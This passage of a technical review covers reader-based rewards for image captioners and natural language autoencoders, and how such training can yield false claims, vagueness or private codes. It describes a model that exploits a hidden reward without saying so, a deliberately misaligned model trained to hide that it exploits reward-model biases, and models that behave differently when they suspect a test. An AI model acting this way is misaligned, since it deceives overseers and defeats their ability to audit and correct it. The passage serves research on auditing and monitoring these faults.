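A further penalty is meant to stop the captioner from avoiding errors by being vague. It applies when a caption contains more than one hedging phrase, such as "possibly", per 90 words, even if the image is unclear. Without the penalty, hedging phrases rose from 0.89 to 1.75 per 100 words, but false claims hardly changed, going from 1.52 to 1.60 per caption.

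Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote the reference captions for training, judged the training and scored the test, so some of the improvement could come from adapting to Gemini's habits. People wrote the reference captions for the 160 test images, and three experts checked about 300 of Gemini's labels and found 87% of them correct. But checking reported errors doesn't show how many Gemini missed. In the same captions, Gemini found 1.52 false claims per caption with the human-written references and only 0.97 without them.

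GPT-5.2 served as a second judge. The rank correlation between its counts of false claims per caption and Gemini's was 0.65 before reinforcement learning and about 0.45 for the trained models. *ClaimDiff-RL* attributes the drop to the remaining errors being subtler. The correlation would also drop if training had removed the errors Gemini detects and left others.

### Checking against a reference and the image

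Lu and colleagues use a similar comparison, in which a frozen vision-language model checks the new caption against a reference caption and the image. The model identifies facts that appear only in the reference and claims that contradict it. An omission counts only if the image shows the missing fact, and a contradiction counts only if the image shows that the new caption is wrong. The model then scores the new caption from 0 to 10 for correctness, completeness and text quality, and the reward combines these scores with weights of 0.05, 0.04 and 0.01.

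They analyse the reward by treating the image as N possible facts, of which the reference mentions m at random. If the new caption makes e false claims, also placed at random, the probability that none of them meets a fact in the reference is

$$P_{\text{escape}} = \prod_{j=0}^{e-1} \frac{N-m-j}{N-j}$$

If there are 20 facts, the reference mentions five, and the caption makes two false claims, the chance that neither is detected is 15/20 × 14/19, or 0.55. If the reference mentions ten facts, the chance falls to 0.24. Each additional false claim makes detection more likely, and a corresponding formula rewards each additional true fact. In this model, the best caption contains every fact and no false claims, however short the reference is. A captioner that imitated the reference could do no better than the reference itself.

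The assumption of randomness is the weak point. The first references came from Qwen3-VL-8B, the captioner's own starting model, which probably mentions prominent things first, as question writers do. A false claim about a corner of the image that the reference omits doesn't contradict the reference. But the judge is also told to check whether the caption matches the image in general, so it may catch some of these claims.

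Lu and colleagues retrained the captioner with parts of the reward removed, to see what each part adds. Automatic judges then scored the captions' coverage and factuality on the CapMAS benchmark.

| Reward | Coverage | Factuality |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.30 | 76.25 |
| Full reward | 73.95 | 81.48 |
| Without the correctness score | 73.34 | 76.03 |
| Without the completeness score | 72.94 | 80.98 |
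| Judge doesn't see the reference | 70.24 | 76.27 |
| Judge doesn't see the image | 73.77 | 81.37 |

Without the correctness score, training increased the captions' coverage but not their factuality. Surprisingly, a judge that could not see the image (last row) gave almost the same gain in factuality as one that could, so most of the gain came from comparing two captions. The image check may matter more when the references are worse, but this experiment gives little evidence of that.

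Lu and colleagues also had people check captions of 500 images from five models, including their own after a second round of training. Qwen3-VL-235B compared the captions with each other to propose inconsistencies with the images, a program removed obvious mistakes, and annotators judged the rest. The annotators confirmed 3,101 (44%) of 7,099 proposed inconsistencies. Lu and colleagues' captioner had 494 confirmed inconsistencies, about one per caption, compared with 442 for Seed 2.0 Pro and 996 for GPT-5.4.

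That is a good result for captions averaging 1,511 words, three to four times the length of the others. But the annotators saw only errors that the judge had proposed, and a long caption describes many things that no other caption mentions, so a false detail about one of them could easily go unnoticed. In one published example, three pedestrians walk from left to right in the starting model's caption and from right to left in the caption after the first round of training. One of the two must be wrong, although Lu and colleagues present the example as a gain in coverage that preserves the correct facts.

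### Usefulness as the standard

In *CaptionQA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that a caption should be judged by what a reader can do with it. Search engines, shopping recommendations and robots' memories use captions in place of images, so a caption needs to contain the details the task requires. The paper's benchmark has 33,027 multiple-choice questions about 657 photographs, documents, product pages and robot scenes, about 50 per image. Qwen2.5-72B answers the questions from the caption alone. GPT-5 answered almost 98% of them correctly from the images, but accuracy was about nine percentage points lower with its captions.

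Like Xing and colleagues, Yang and colleagues removed questions that a model could guess. They had Qwen2.5-72B attempt each question ten times with neither image nor caption, and discarded those it answered correctly at a rate above a threshold set slightly higher than chance. This works well for questions that can be guessed from their wording alone, but it doesn't catch guesses that the caption makes possible. "What colour is the vehicle?" is hard to guess alone, but a caption that mentions a fire engine will lead the reader to answer "red", even if the caption never mentions the colour.

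Except on yes/no questions, the reader can also answer that the caption doesn't contain the information. This answer earns 1/K + 0.05, where K is the number of ordinary options, so it scores slightly higher than a random guess. Yang and colleagues intend the rule to favour a caption that omits a detail over one that misleads. For the dark photograph, "the kite's colour is unclear" now earns 0.30, but "red" still earns 0.6. The rule discourages a guess only when the captioner is less than 30% confident in it.

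The benchmark measures truth better than a bare accuracy score does, but incompletely, because it doesn't penalize false claims that no question covers. Fifty questions cover more claims than three, and the questions about photographs include a category on hallucination. The benchmark also reports how often the reader declined to answer, which helps separate missing information from misleading information.

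One result suggests that shorter captions could limit such claims with little loss in score. When the prompts asked for longer captions, the average length rose from 317 to 471 words, but scores improved by only 0.35 points. The longer captions also left more for a person to check.

Yang and colleagues had people correct questions on which GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed. In samples of 50 questions per domain, accuracy rose from 86–88% to 95–100%. These corrections matter for the truth of captions because a wrong answer key rewards a false caption, but they don't check the captions themselves.

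### Size and generality of the effect

The small fall in CapRL's correctness is the most direct evidence that a reader reward makes captions less true. It concerns one captioner with 3 billion parameters, and Tang and colleagues don't report having people check its captions. Lu and colleagues gave CapRL a factuality score of 63.76, far below Qwen3-VL-8B's 76.25, but Qwen3-VL-8B is larger and newer than the model CapRL started from, so the gap can't be attributed to the reward.

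All the captioners trained in these experiments were Qwen models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. The results don't establish that reader rewards generally increase falsehood, or that the loss would stay below one point with a larger captioner or longer training. Human annotators would have to check a random sample of claims from captions written before and after training, including claims that no question or reference covers.

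## Describing activations so that another model can rebuild them

Researchers have tested descriptions of activations by how much a second model can recover from them, because nobody can check such a description just by looking. They began with single neurons, the units that make up a network, and later moved to whole activations.

### Predicting a neuron's activity from its description

Šekrst and Geld recount how Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated the work of describing neurons in GPT-2, an early language model, in 2023. One model describes what the passages that most activate a neuron have in common. A simulator then uses this description to predict how active the neuron will be on each word of other passages. The closer the predictions are to the neuron's real activity, the higher the description scores.

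Suppose the description is "words for fruit" and the test sentence is "She picked cherries today". The simulator predicts activity of 0, 0, 10 and 0 on the four words, and the real activity is 0, 0, 8 and 2. The correlation is 0.97, which is a high score. But Bills and colleagues pointed out that the test cannot distinguish what a neuron responds to from something that occurs alongside it. If cherries and strawberries are the only fruit and the only red things in the test passages, "words for fruit" will score just as well for a neuron that responds to red things. The description would fail on a passage that mentions a banana, because the simulator would predict activity for a fruit that isn't red.

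Researchers later applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders, which split activations into a large set of components, only a few of which are active at a time. A sparse autoencoder can have millions of components, too many for people to describe, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* presents a pipeline in which language models write the descriptions. It also introduces five new ways to score them.

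These scores evaluate a description of one component over many texts. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead describes a whole activation at one position in one text, and the score is used to train the explainer.

### The two models in an NLA

The method of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues uses three copies of the same language model. The first is the target, the model whose activations they want to understand, and it stays frozen. The second becomes the explainer, which they call the activation verbaliser, and the third becomes the reader, or activation reconstructor. Training repeats four steps:

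1. The target reads a text, and a program records its activation at one layer and one position, scaled to length 1.
2. The explainer gets a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector, with the activation inserted in place of one word. It writes several descriptions, each made up of a few short paragraphs.
3. The reader, which has only the layers up to the recorded one, reads each description. A learned linear map turns its final activation into the rebuilt vector.
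4. One update moves the reader's rebuilt vectors closer to the originals. Another makes the explainer more likely to write the descriptions that gave the best reconstructions.

With h for the activation, z for the description and r(z) for the rebuilt vector, the training minimises the average squared distance L. The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares L with the error of always returning the mean activation h̄:

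$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h - r(z)\rVert^2\big], \qquad \text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{L}{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2\big]}$$

Suppose there are two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the reader rebuilds them as (0.8, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.6). The squared distances are 0.08 and 0.32, so their average, L, is 0.20. Always returning the mean, (0.5, 0.5), would give an error of 0.50. The FVE is therefore 1 − 0.20/0.50, or 0.6, compared with 1 for perfect reconstruction.

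Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, mostly at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, and reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. FVE measures how closely the rebuilt activations match the originals, so an FVE of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of the claims in the descriptions are true. FVE is still the main criterion NLA users apply, according to *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026).

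### The warm start and the KL penalty

An explainer that starts as a copy of the target writes nonsense, because it has never received a vector from the middle of a network in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text that break off at a random point and describes what a language model must be "thinking about" as it predicts the next word. The explainer learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reader learns the reverse. This warm start alone typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

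Claude Opus 4.5 never sees the activation, so the first descriptions are guesses based on the text, and the explainer learns to reproduce them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

Reinforcement learning then improves the reconstruction, with a KL penalty for departing from the warm-started explainer. The penalty helps keep the text in fluent English and in the style of the summaries. But if the warm-started explainer often invents names, the penalty does little to discourage them.

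The objective doesn't require explanations to be readable or true. Whether they are readable depends largely on the starting point. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the FVE went up. Whether the explanations are true depends on whether true statements happen to help the reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think enough training would probably produce a private code even with the warm start, but they haven't observed this, and they found little sign of one in their paraphrase tests.

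The explainer could also copy the text that the target was reading, which would help the reader but reveal nothing about the target's internal state. The Claude NLAs can't always copy the full text, because their descriptions are shorter than many of the texts, but some descriptions quote whole sentences. To measure how much copying could help the reader, Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained a reader on only the last 12 tokens (words or parts of words) of each text. It reached an FVE of 0.64, which is within the range of the Claude NLAs, although the target model was different (Qwen3-8B).

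However, copying can't explain everything in the descriptions. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied NLAs to 12 models that others had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The descriptions named the word at 14% to 27% of positions. The explainer can't have copied a word that the model never said, but it may have inferred the word from traces of the hints in the activation.

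The objective can also fail to reward a true and informative statement. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, give an example with four equally likely activations, pointing right, left, up and down. A description that correctly says "horizontal" rules out two of the four. But the remaining two point in opposite directions, so their mean is zero, just like the mean of all four. For vectors of length 1, the reader's lowest possible expected error is

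$$2 - 2\,\lVert \mu(z)\rVert$$

where μ(z) is the mean of the activations that are compatible with the description. This is 2 with or without the word "horizontal". The explainer gets no reward for having halved the possibilities.

### Whether the descriptions become more informative

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions on five kinds of question with known answers and found that scores rose during training for all three Claude models. Some gains were small, such as the rise from 83% to 86% for descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations on a set of classification questions. A language model with the full text would probably do well on all five tests, so the results show that the descriptions improve but not that an NLA is the best way to get the information.

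Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models and gave the descriptions to a reader that had not trained with the explainer. They tested whether the descriptions contained details or only a general topic. "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", for example, have the same topic but opposite answers to the question of who lent the book. They compared the probability the reader gave to the correct answer when it had the right description and when it had the description of a closely related text. The difference in log probability was 0.6 to 1.1 after the warm start, and rose to 1.2 to 2.4 within a few hundred updates. At 1.2, the correct answer is about 3.3 times as probable with the right description as with the other one, and at 2.4 about 11 times. The training therefore added information that an independent reader could use.

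Descriptions can help a model state things that it can't report from the text. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to guess the age group of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written and the native language of an essay's author. With almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, the model was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. The advantage depends on the model, since the larger Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone.

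More training doesn't always help, though. In Bazzani and Mossing's runs, every score improved sharply over the first 100 of 500 training steps. After that, the descriptions became worse at revealing a book's period and at naming the technique behind an answer to a mathematics problem, even as reconstruction continued to improve. They suggest that details useful to an auditor may give way to details that do more for reconstruction. The score on a further test, of whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, stopped improving after the first 100 steps, perhaps because activations contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise. In support of this, they cite *Would this change your answer?*, which found that NLAs did not help to predict which changes to a prompt would change a model's behaviour.

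### Editing a description to change the output

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested some descriptions by editing them and altering the activation to match. One test used a couplet with the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, the descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". The reader turned both versions into vectors. With Δ for the difference between them and α for the strength of the change, they altered the activation at the end of the line:

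$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

With a large enough α, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the method worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were incoherent, such as one that ended with "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the vector rebuilt from the edited description did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6. Replacement worked consistently in Haiku 3.5, with an NLA for the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

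This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because a vector built from text about mice might push the model towards "mouse" whatever it had been planning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recognise this problem, and a second experiment partly avoids it. A user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description of the model's activations and steered the model with the difference between the vectors built from the two versions. It then gave odd numbers more often than with a random vector of the same kind, although the edit did not directly name the new answer.

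Šekrst and Geld offer another reading. The added vector may act like a statement in the prompt that even numbers are penalised, and the model responds to it. That would show that the altered state influences the choice, but not that the state is a belief about rewards, as the description implies. The result also depends on small details of the prompt, and it did not seem to reproduce on the public version of the model.

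Another case gives better support because it led to a finding that could be confirmed without the NLA. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one transcript, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data in which prompts had been translated into English but answers had been left in the original language, and they later found such data. The case shows that the descriptions can suggest useful hypotheses, though it doesn't establish that each description was correct.

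### Signs that a model suspects a test

Developers test models in simulated situations, and a model that recognises the simulation may behave better than it would in real use. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to detect suspicion that a model doesn't mention. For each transcript, they chose 50 random tokens from the model's responses and had the NLA describe the activation at each one. They counted a transcript as showing suspicion if a grading model found signs of it in any of the 50 descriptions. The grading model agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions.

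By this measure, Opus 4.6 showed awareness in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions during coding and on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a common coding benchmark. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the method, compares these rates with less than 1% for real conversations. The rate exceeded 5% on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced any suspicion.

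The rule of counting any one of 50 descriptions has a large effect on these figures. If each description has an independent chance f of being flagged, the chance for the whole transcript is

$$1 - (1-f)^{50}$$

An f of 0.6% gives about 26%, so the figure for SWE-bench Verified could come from fewer than one description in 100. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn against reading the percentages as the strength of the model's suspicion and recommend using them only to compare evaluations. The measure also misses cases. In a test that gives the model an opportunity for blackmail, the NLA detected awareness less often than the model's output stated it openly, apparently because the 50 tokens rarely fell near the statement.

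Nobody can observe what the model suspects, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction. It rose when they steered the model towards a representation of being tested and fell when they steered it away. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more realistic. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several differences were within the noise.

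These checks make it likely that the NLA detects some real difference between tests and ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld object that the checks don't identify what the difference is. An activation that represents only the format of a benchmark, or the artificial tone of a prompt, would respond to the same changes in the same way, so the evidence doesn't show that the model believes it is being tested.

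### Auditing a model with a hidden motive

A practical test of these descriptions is whether they help an investigator find something that a model has learned to conceal. The test used a version of Haiku 3.5 that researchers had deliberately misaligned. They first trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study, which listed 52 biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, supposedly shared by all reward models (the models that score answers during training). They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

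The investigator was a model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could talk to the target and use various tools. It won if its report established that the target knew about the biases as a documented phenomenon. In a typical win, it prompted the target for a recipe, saw that it included chocolate, and then found a description that linked the behaviour to known biases of reward models. According to Anthropic, the investigator won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and no access to the training data, and less than 3% of the time without an NLA, even with other interpretability tools.

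The NLA helped considerably, but the investigator still failed in at least 85% of its attempts. When the investigator had access to the right part of the training data, a simple search worked well and the NLA added nothing. The NLA also didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the investigator found. It mainly helped connect those behaviours to a common cause.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained this NLA on general text that did not include the invented documents, but both of its models started as copies of the misaligned target, which had already been trained on those documents. An explanation that mentions the Oxford study might therefore come from what the explainer learned in that earlier training, prompted by something in the activation. That may not matter to an investigator who only wants to know what the target has learned, but it would make the explanation poor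 evidence that the activation itself represented the study.

### False claims and declining prose

To measure how often the descriptions are wrong, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Haiku 4.5 compare the descriptions' claims with the text that Opus 4.6 had been reading. Haiku judged 64% of claims about the general theme to be correct, compared with 28% of claims about named people, places or things and 24% of claims about details such as quotations. Most of the false claims were still related to the text. For example, the description for a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage did not mention.

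They therefore recommend reading the descriptions for their themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several nearby positions, since these were more often true. Both recommendations are based on claims about the text, which anyone with the text can check. The same pattern may not hold for claims about what the model plans or believes.

Training did not reduce the rate of false claims for the Claude models, and the writing got steadily worse. In informal experiments, removing a logarithm from the explainer's reward slowed training but gave noticeably better writing at the same FVE, so part of the decline may be avoidable.

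Lek and colleagues found a worse trend on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. As reconstruction improved, the share of unsupported claims and the number of writing defects rose. By the end, the text contradicted or failed to support 78% to 84% of the claims. The figure was between 76% and 93% for the four NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had released for open models. In one case, the singer's real name in the text was Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the names in the description were Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

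An unsupported claim isn't necessarily false. A claim about what the model expects to come next could be correct about the activation without having any support in the text so far. Lek and colleagues state that their measure concerns the text, not the model's computation. But an invented name is hard to defend as correct about the activation, and three different names can't all be right.

### Starting from false descriptions

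The warm start gives the explainer its first descriptions, so it matters how much the warm start influences the final ones. A study cited by Lek and colleagues examined this by retraining the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B with the released code and changing only the summaries that Claude wrote for the warm start.

In the first experiment, every summary ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The researchers chose this sentence because Qwen surely holds no such view. After the warm start, the explainer reliably added it to its descriptions. Reinforcement learning removed it completely in fewer than 100 steps, 12% of the run, probably because descriptions were limited to 150 tokens and a sentence that is the same for every activation uses up space without helping the reader.

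The second experiment made the irrelevant material harder to remove. Claude wove a love of Carthage into the summaries, for example by comparing the structure of a list to "Carthage's legendary merchant networks". The share of descriptions that mentioned Carthage fell to 9% after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200. At the end of the run, 2 out of 1,000 descriptions mentioned Carthage, one of them in a reference to Carthage College, and neither expressed any affection for it.

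Both results favour the method. An NLA doesn't simply repeat the opinions in the warm start, at least when they are irrelevant to the activation.

For the third experiment, Claude had to write false statements related to the text. For example, a summary of an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art claimed that the art came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. Once training was finished, Claude Opus 4.8 judged the descriptions of 1,000 new texts claim by claim, with partial credit. The researchers call a claim plausible if it is true of the text, but Jacovi and Goldberg use the word differently.

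| Summaries used for the warm start | FVE after the warm start | FVE at the end | Plausible claims after the warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from false summaries almost caught up with the ordinary NLA in reconstruction, with a final FVE of 0.68 compared with 0.70, but 99.3% of its claims remained implausible. Someone who saw only the FVEs would have no reason to suspect that the ordinary NLA made true claims about ten times as often. The ordinary NLA also lost nearly two-thirds of its plausible claims during the training that improved its reconstruction.

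One possible explanation is that a few true words are enough. Even when told to write only falsehoods, Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly. Earlier work found that the final paragraph of a description, which deals with this last word, affects the reader's reconstruction far more than the other paragraphs do. An NLA trained on final paragraphs alone reached an FVE of 0.67.

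The false claims may also contain usable information. If Claude invents one kind of falsehood for cookery and another for law, a reader can learn to identify the subject from the kind of falsehood. This would work like the invented dog that signalled a red kite, although here the pattern would come from the warm start. Both explanations could be true, and the experiment doesn't separate them. The KL penalty may also have contributed, since for this NLA it favours text that resembles the false summaries.

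The study used one small, fairly old model and 20,000 documents, compared with 100,000 in the original recipe. That may be why its ordinary NLA reached an FVE of only 0.70, compared with 0.75 in the original. The descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations contained far more true claims at a lower FVE of 0.61, so the 7.6% figure should not be applied to larger models. This also supports the study's main point, because the NLA that reconstructed activations better produced much less truthful descriptions.

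### Changing what the training rewards

If reconstruction doesn't reward truth, an obvious remedy is to add a reward that does. Bazzani and Mossing first trained an NLA for 500 steps in the usual way, then continued for 50 steps with Claude Opus 4.8 as a judge. The judge saw the text and four possible continuations, and scored each description from 1 to 9 for accuracy. With s for this score, they added

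$$\beta\,\frac{s-5}{4}, \qquad \beta = 0.0213$$

to the reconstruction reward. The best score adds 0.0213 and the worst subtracts the same amount, which was enough to account for about half of the variation in the reward. The claims about the text became substantially more accurate. Most other scores hardly changed, although the NLA became less sensitive to concepts that the researchers had injected into the activations.

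An explainer penalized for false claims throughout training avoided errors by becoming vague. For an announcement by a Korean language programme, the ordinary NLA invented connections to Berkeley and to Loyola in Chicago, while the penalized one described an "academic event or presentation announcement" in a "likely university setting". Captioners had similarly become vague when judges punished errors more than omissions.

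Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task instead. In their method, Flow-NLA, the reader gets the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and has to remove the noise. In the example with four directions, a noisy copy might lie halfway between right and up. "Horizontal" now helps, because it rules out "up". On all three models, the descriptions stayed nearly as useful as with ordinary training. They also had fewer writing defects, and unsupported claims increased less. But this reward doesn't compare claims with the text either, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that it can still favour unsupported wording.

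The reader of a finished NLA is little help in finding the remaining errors. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) found that it ranked an original description above a copy with one falsified claim only 60.2% of the time. Bazzani and Mossing's judge can check claims about the text better because it has the text. An auditor would use an NLA to learn about the model's inner state, but the judge cannot check claims about that, so its instructions are to give them neither credit nor penalty.

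## Finding false claims and private codes

Training that rewards an explainer when its reader succeeds can leave false claims in the explanations. The reader may ignore a false claim, so the error doesn't lower the reward, or may have learned to extract correct information from it, so the claim raises the reward and has become part of a private code. An auditor needs several tests, because a test that detects one kind of false claim can miss the other.

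### Swapping two words leaves the reward unchanged

Suppose an explainer describes kites, half red and half blue, and a reader has to name each kite's colour from its description. The table shows the reward for each way of using "red", with "blue" taking the other meaning.

| | Reader takes "red" to mean red | Reader takes "red" to mean blue |
|---|---|---|
| Explainer writes "red" for red kites | 1 | 0 |
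| Explainer writes "red" for blue kites | 0 | 1 |

If both models swap the two words, the reader still names every colour correctly, but every description is false. The same argument covers longer texts. Let σ be a rule that exchanges words. If the explainer writes σ(z) wherever it used to write z, and a new reader r′ reverses the exchange before answering, then

$$r'(\sigma(z)) = r\big(\sigma^{-1}(\sigma(z))\big) = r(z)$$

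All the answers stay the same, and so do all the rewards.

Two models that start with ordinary English can't easily reach the swapped solution, because they would have to change together. Let a be the share of cases in which the explainer uses the swapped meanings, and b the same share for the reader. If they vary independently, the expected reward is

$$R = (1-a)(1-b) + ab$$

The reward is 1 when both models use English and 1 when both have swapped, but only 0.5 when each swaps half the time. A warm start puts both models on the English side of this dip. If the explainer then swaps the words in a fifth of cases, the reward falls to 0.8, and training pushes the explainer back toward English. But if neither model starts out using a word consistently, the reward rises equally toward either meaning, and the one they settle on is a matter of chance. A warm start gives little protection to words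 that the task doesn't need. If no question is ever about dogs, the pair loses no reward by starting to use "dog" as a signal for red.

A fixed reader keeps b at 0, so the reward is 1 − a and every swap lowers it.

A KL penalty is larger for the swapped solution than for the truthful one if the starting model usually wrote the right word. Suppose it wrote "red" for a red kite 98% of the time and "blue" 2% of the time. With λ at 0.05, the penalty is 0.05 × ln(1/0.98), or 0.001, for an explainer that always writes "red", and 0.05 × ln(1/0.02), or 0.196, for one that always writes "blue". If the starting model wrote each word half the time, the penalty is 0.035 for both explainers and no longer favours the correct word. Codes are therefore most likely for details that the starting model did not report reliably.

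### Two experiments in which the language drifted

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, trained a French-to-English translation model and an English-to-German one as a pair. The first model's reward depended only on the probability the second assigned to the correct German translation, and nothing in the training checked the intermediate English. They scored both languages by BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100. The German improved from 16.30 to 24.51, while the English fell from 27.18 to 12.38. Training only the second model raised the German score to 22.37, so most of the improvement did not require the English to drift.

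One pair of models had started to use "punk" for "child", a meaning the word never had in the training data. The pair did this in 15 of the 35 development examples in which the human translation contained "child". The German model read "punk" and wrote "kind", the German word for child.

Lee and colleagues then added a reward for English to which a separate language model assigned high probability. When that model was trained on Wikipedia, the English score recovered to 21.63. The model scores the English without the source sentence, so it can penalize "punk sitting sitting" as bad English but can't detect that "punk" should be "child". Adding another reward, for English that matched a photograph of the scene, raised the score to 23.65, and they no longer saw substitutions like "punk". The German score also rose, to 27.87, so making the English more readable did not make the German translations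 worse.

Lazaridou and colleagues distinguished three kinds of drift in the experiment with cartoon scenes. Structural drift damages the grammar, and semantic drift breaks the link between words and the source. In pragmatic drift, the text is fluent and true, but the trained reader takes more from it than a person would, as with "Mike has a hat".

They measured grammar by the log probability of a message under a language model, which was about −9 for an ordinary captioning model and −442 for the explainer that wrote "camping camping". But the explainer that used "tree" to mean the ground scored −10.2, and on a similar measure that took the picture into account, it scored −8.8, compared with −7.8 for the captioning model, so neither score would have raised concern. Testing this explainer's messages on people gave a clearer warning, since they succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 92% for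 the trained reader.

### Four tests for an audit

These experiments suggest tests that an auditor can run on any explainer and reader. It makes sense to start with the cheapest:

1. Have an uninvolved model paraphrase or translate the text, and score it again with the original reader. A large drop suggests that the reader depended on the exact wording.
2. Delete one claim at a time. A drop means that the reader used the claim, though perhaps only for its general topic.
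3. Flip one claim at a time, replacing a single detail with a specific alternative. A drop means that the claim is grounded, so the reader depends on that detail. Then check the claim against the source. A claim that is grounded but false may be part of a code.
4. Repeat the flips with an independent reader, which has never seen this explainer's texts. If the drops disappear for false claims but remain for true ones, the false claims belong to a private code.

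An invented example shows why paraphrasing isn't enough. A photograph shows a red kite, and a reader has to choose the kite's colour from four options. One explainer signals red by starting its caption with "There is", and another by mentioning a dog that isn't in the photograph. Neither caption mentions the kite. The numbers are the reader's chances of answering correctly.

| Test | "There is a girl in a green coat." | "A girl in a green coat stands near a dog." |
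|---|---|---|
| Original caption, trained reader | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Paraphrase | 0.25 | 0.97 |
| Delete the coat / delete the dog | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| Change green to brown / change the dog to a cat | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| Original caption, independent reader | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The paraphrase removes "There is" and exposes the code in the wording. But an accurate paraphrase must still mention the dog, because the dog is part of the caption's meaning. A code carried by consistently false content can therefore survive any number of paraphrases and translations.

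A grounded false claim can be a public clue rather than a private code. For example, the NLA of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wrongly named a Korean chronicle, but any reader could still infer that the passage was about Korean history. Distinguishing such a clue from a private convention requires an independent reader.

Flipping claims one at a time can miss a signal that is repeated. If two false claims both signal red, changing one may have no effect because the reader still has the other. The auditor would have to flip them together, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of claims.

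### Tests on the Claude NLAs

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the first two tests on their own NLAs. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. They conclude that there is little evidence of steganography, meaning information hidden in the text beyond what it states.

Two other changes lowered the FVE substantially, possibly more so late in training: summarizing the explanation in two or three sentences, and rewriting it for coherence, which removed contradictory claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that both changes remove information, so a drop is expected and isn't clear evidence of a code. That is reasonable, but contradictory claims can't all be true, so the coherence rewrite probably removed some false claims that the reader was using. Those claims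 may have been public clues or part of a code, and this test can't distinguish the two.

In the deletion test, removing true claims from descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations damaged the reconstruction more than removing false ones. Removing false claims related to the text did more damage than removing unrelated false ones. These patterns held on average but were noisy for single texts. The researchers call the reader only a weak verifier of individual claims.

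Denamganaï tested one released NLA and got a similar result. The NLA's reader matched descriptions to the right activations in all 320 comparisons with descriptions from other conversations. Against copies with one falsified claim, it succeeded 60.2% of the time, but this was over only 35 comparisons, with a standard error of 6.7 points, so the result could be chance. The "true" description in each comparison was the NLA's own, which may have contained false claims.

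Denamganaï attributes the difference to training, in which the reader rebuilds one activation and never has to reject a rival description. Having an uninvolved model paraphrase the description worsened the result by only 2.1% of the distance to another activation's description. Denamganaï concludes that private conventions did not cause the failure. The paraphrase result makes a code in the wording unlikely, but some of the false content could still work as a code.

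### Flipping claims in a released NLA

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (July 2026), Hiskias Dingeto ran the flip test on 1,517 specific claims from the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The score is the cosine similarity between the original activation h and the rebuilt one ĥ, rescaled so that 0 is the average for mismatched pairs and 1 is perfect. With z for the description and z′ for the same description with claim c flipped,

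$$\tilde r(z) = \frac{\cos(\hat h, h) - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}, \qquad \Delta(c) = \tilde r(z) - \tilde r(z')$$

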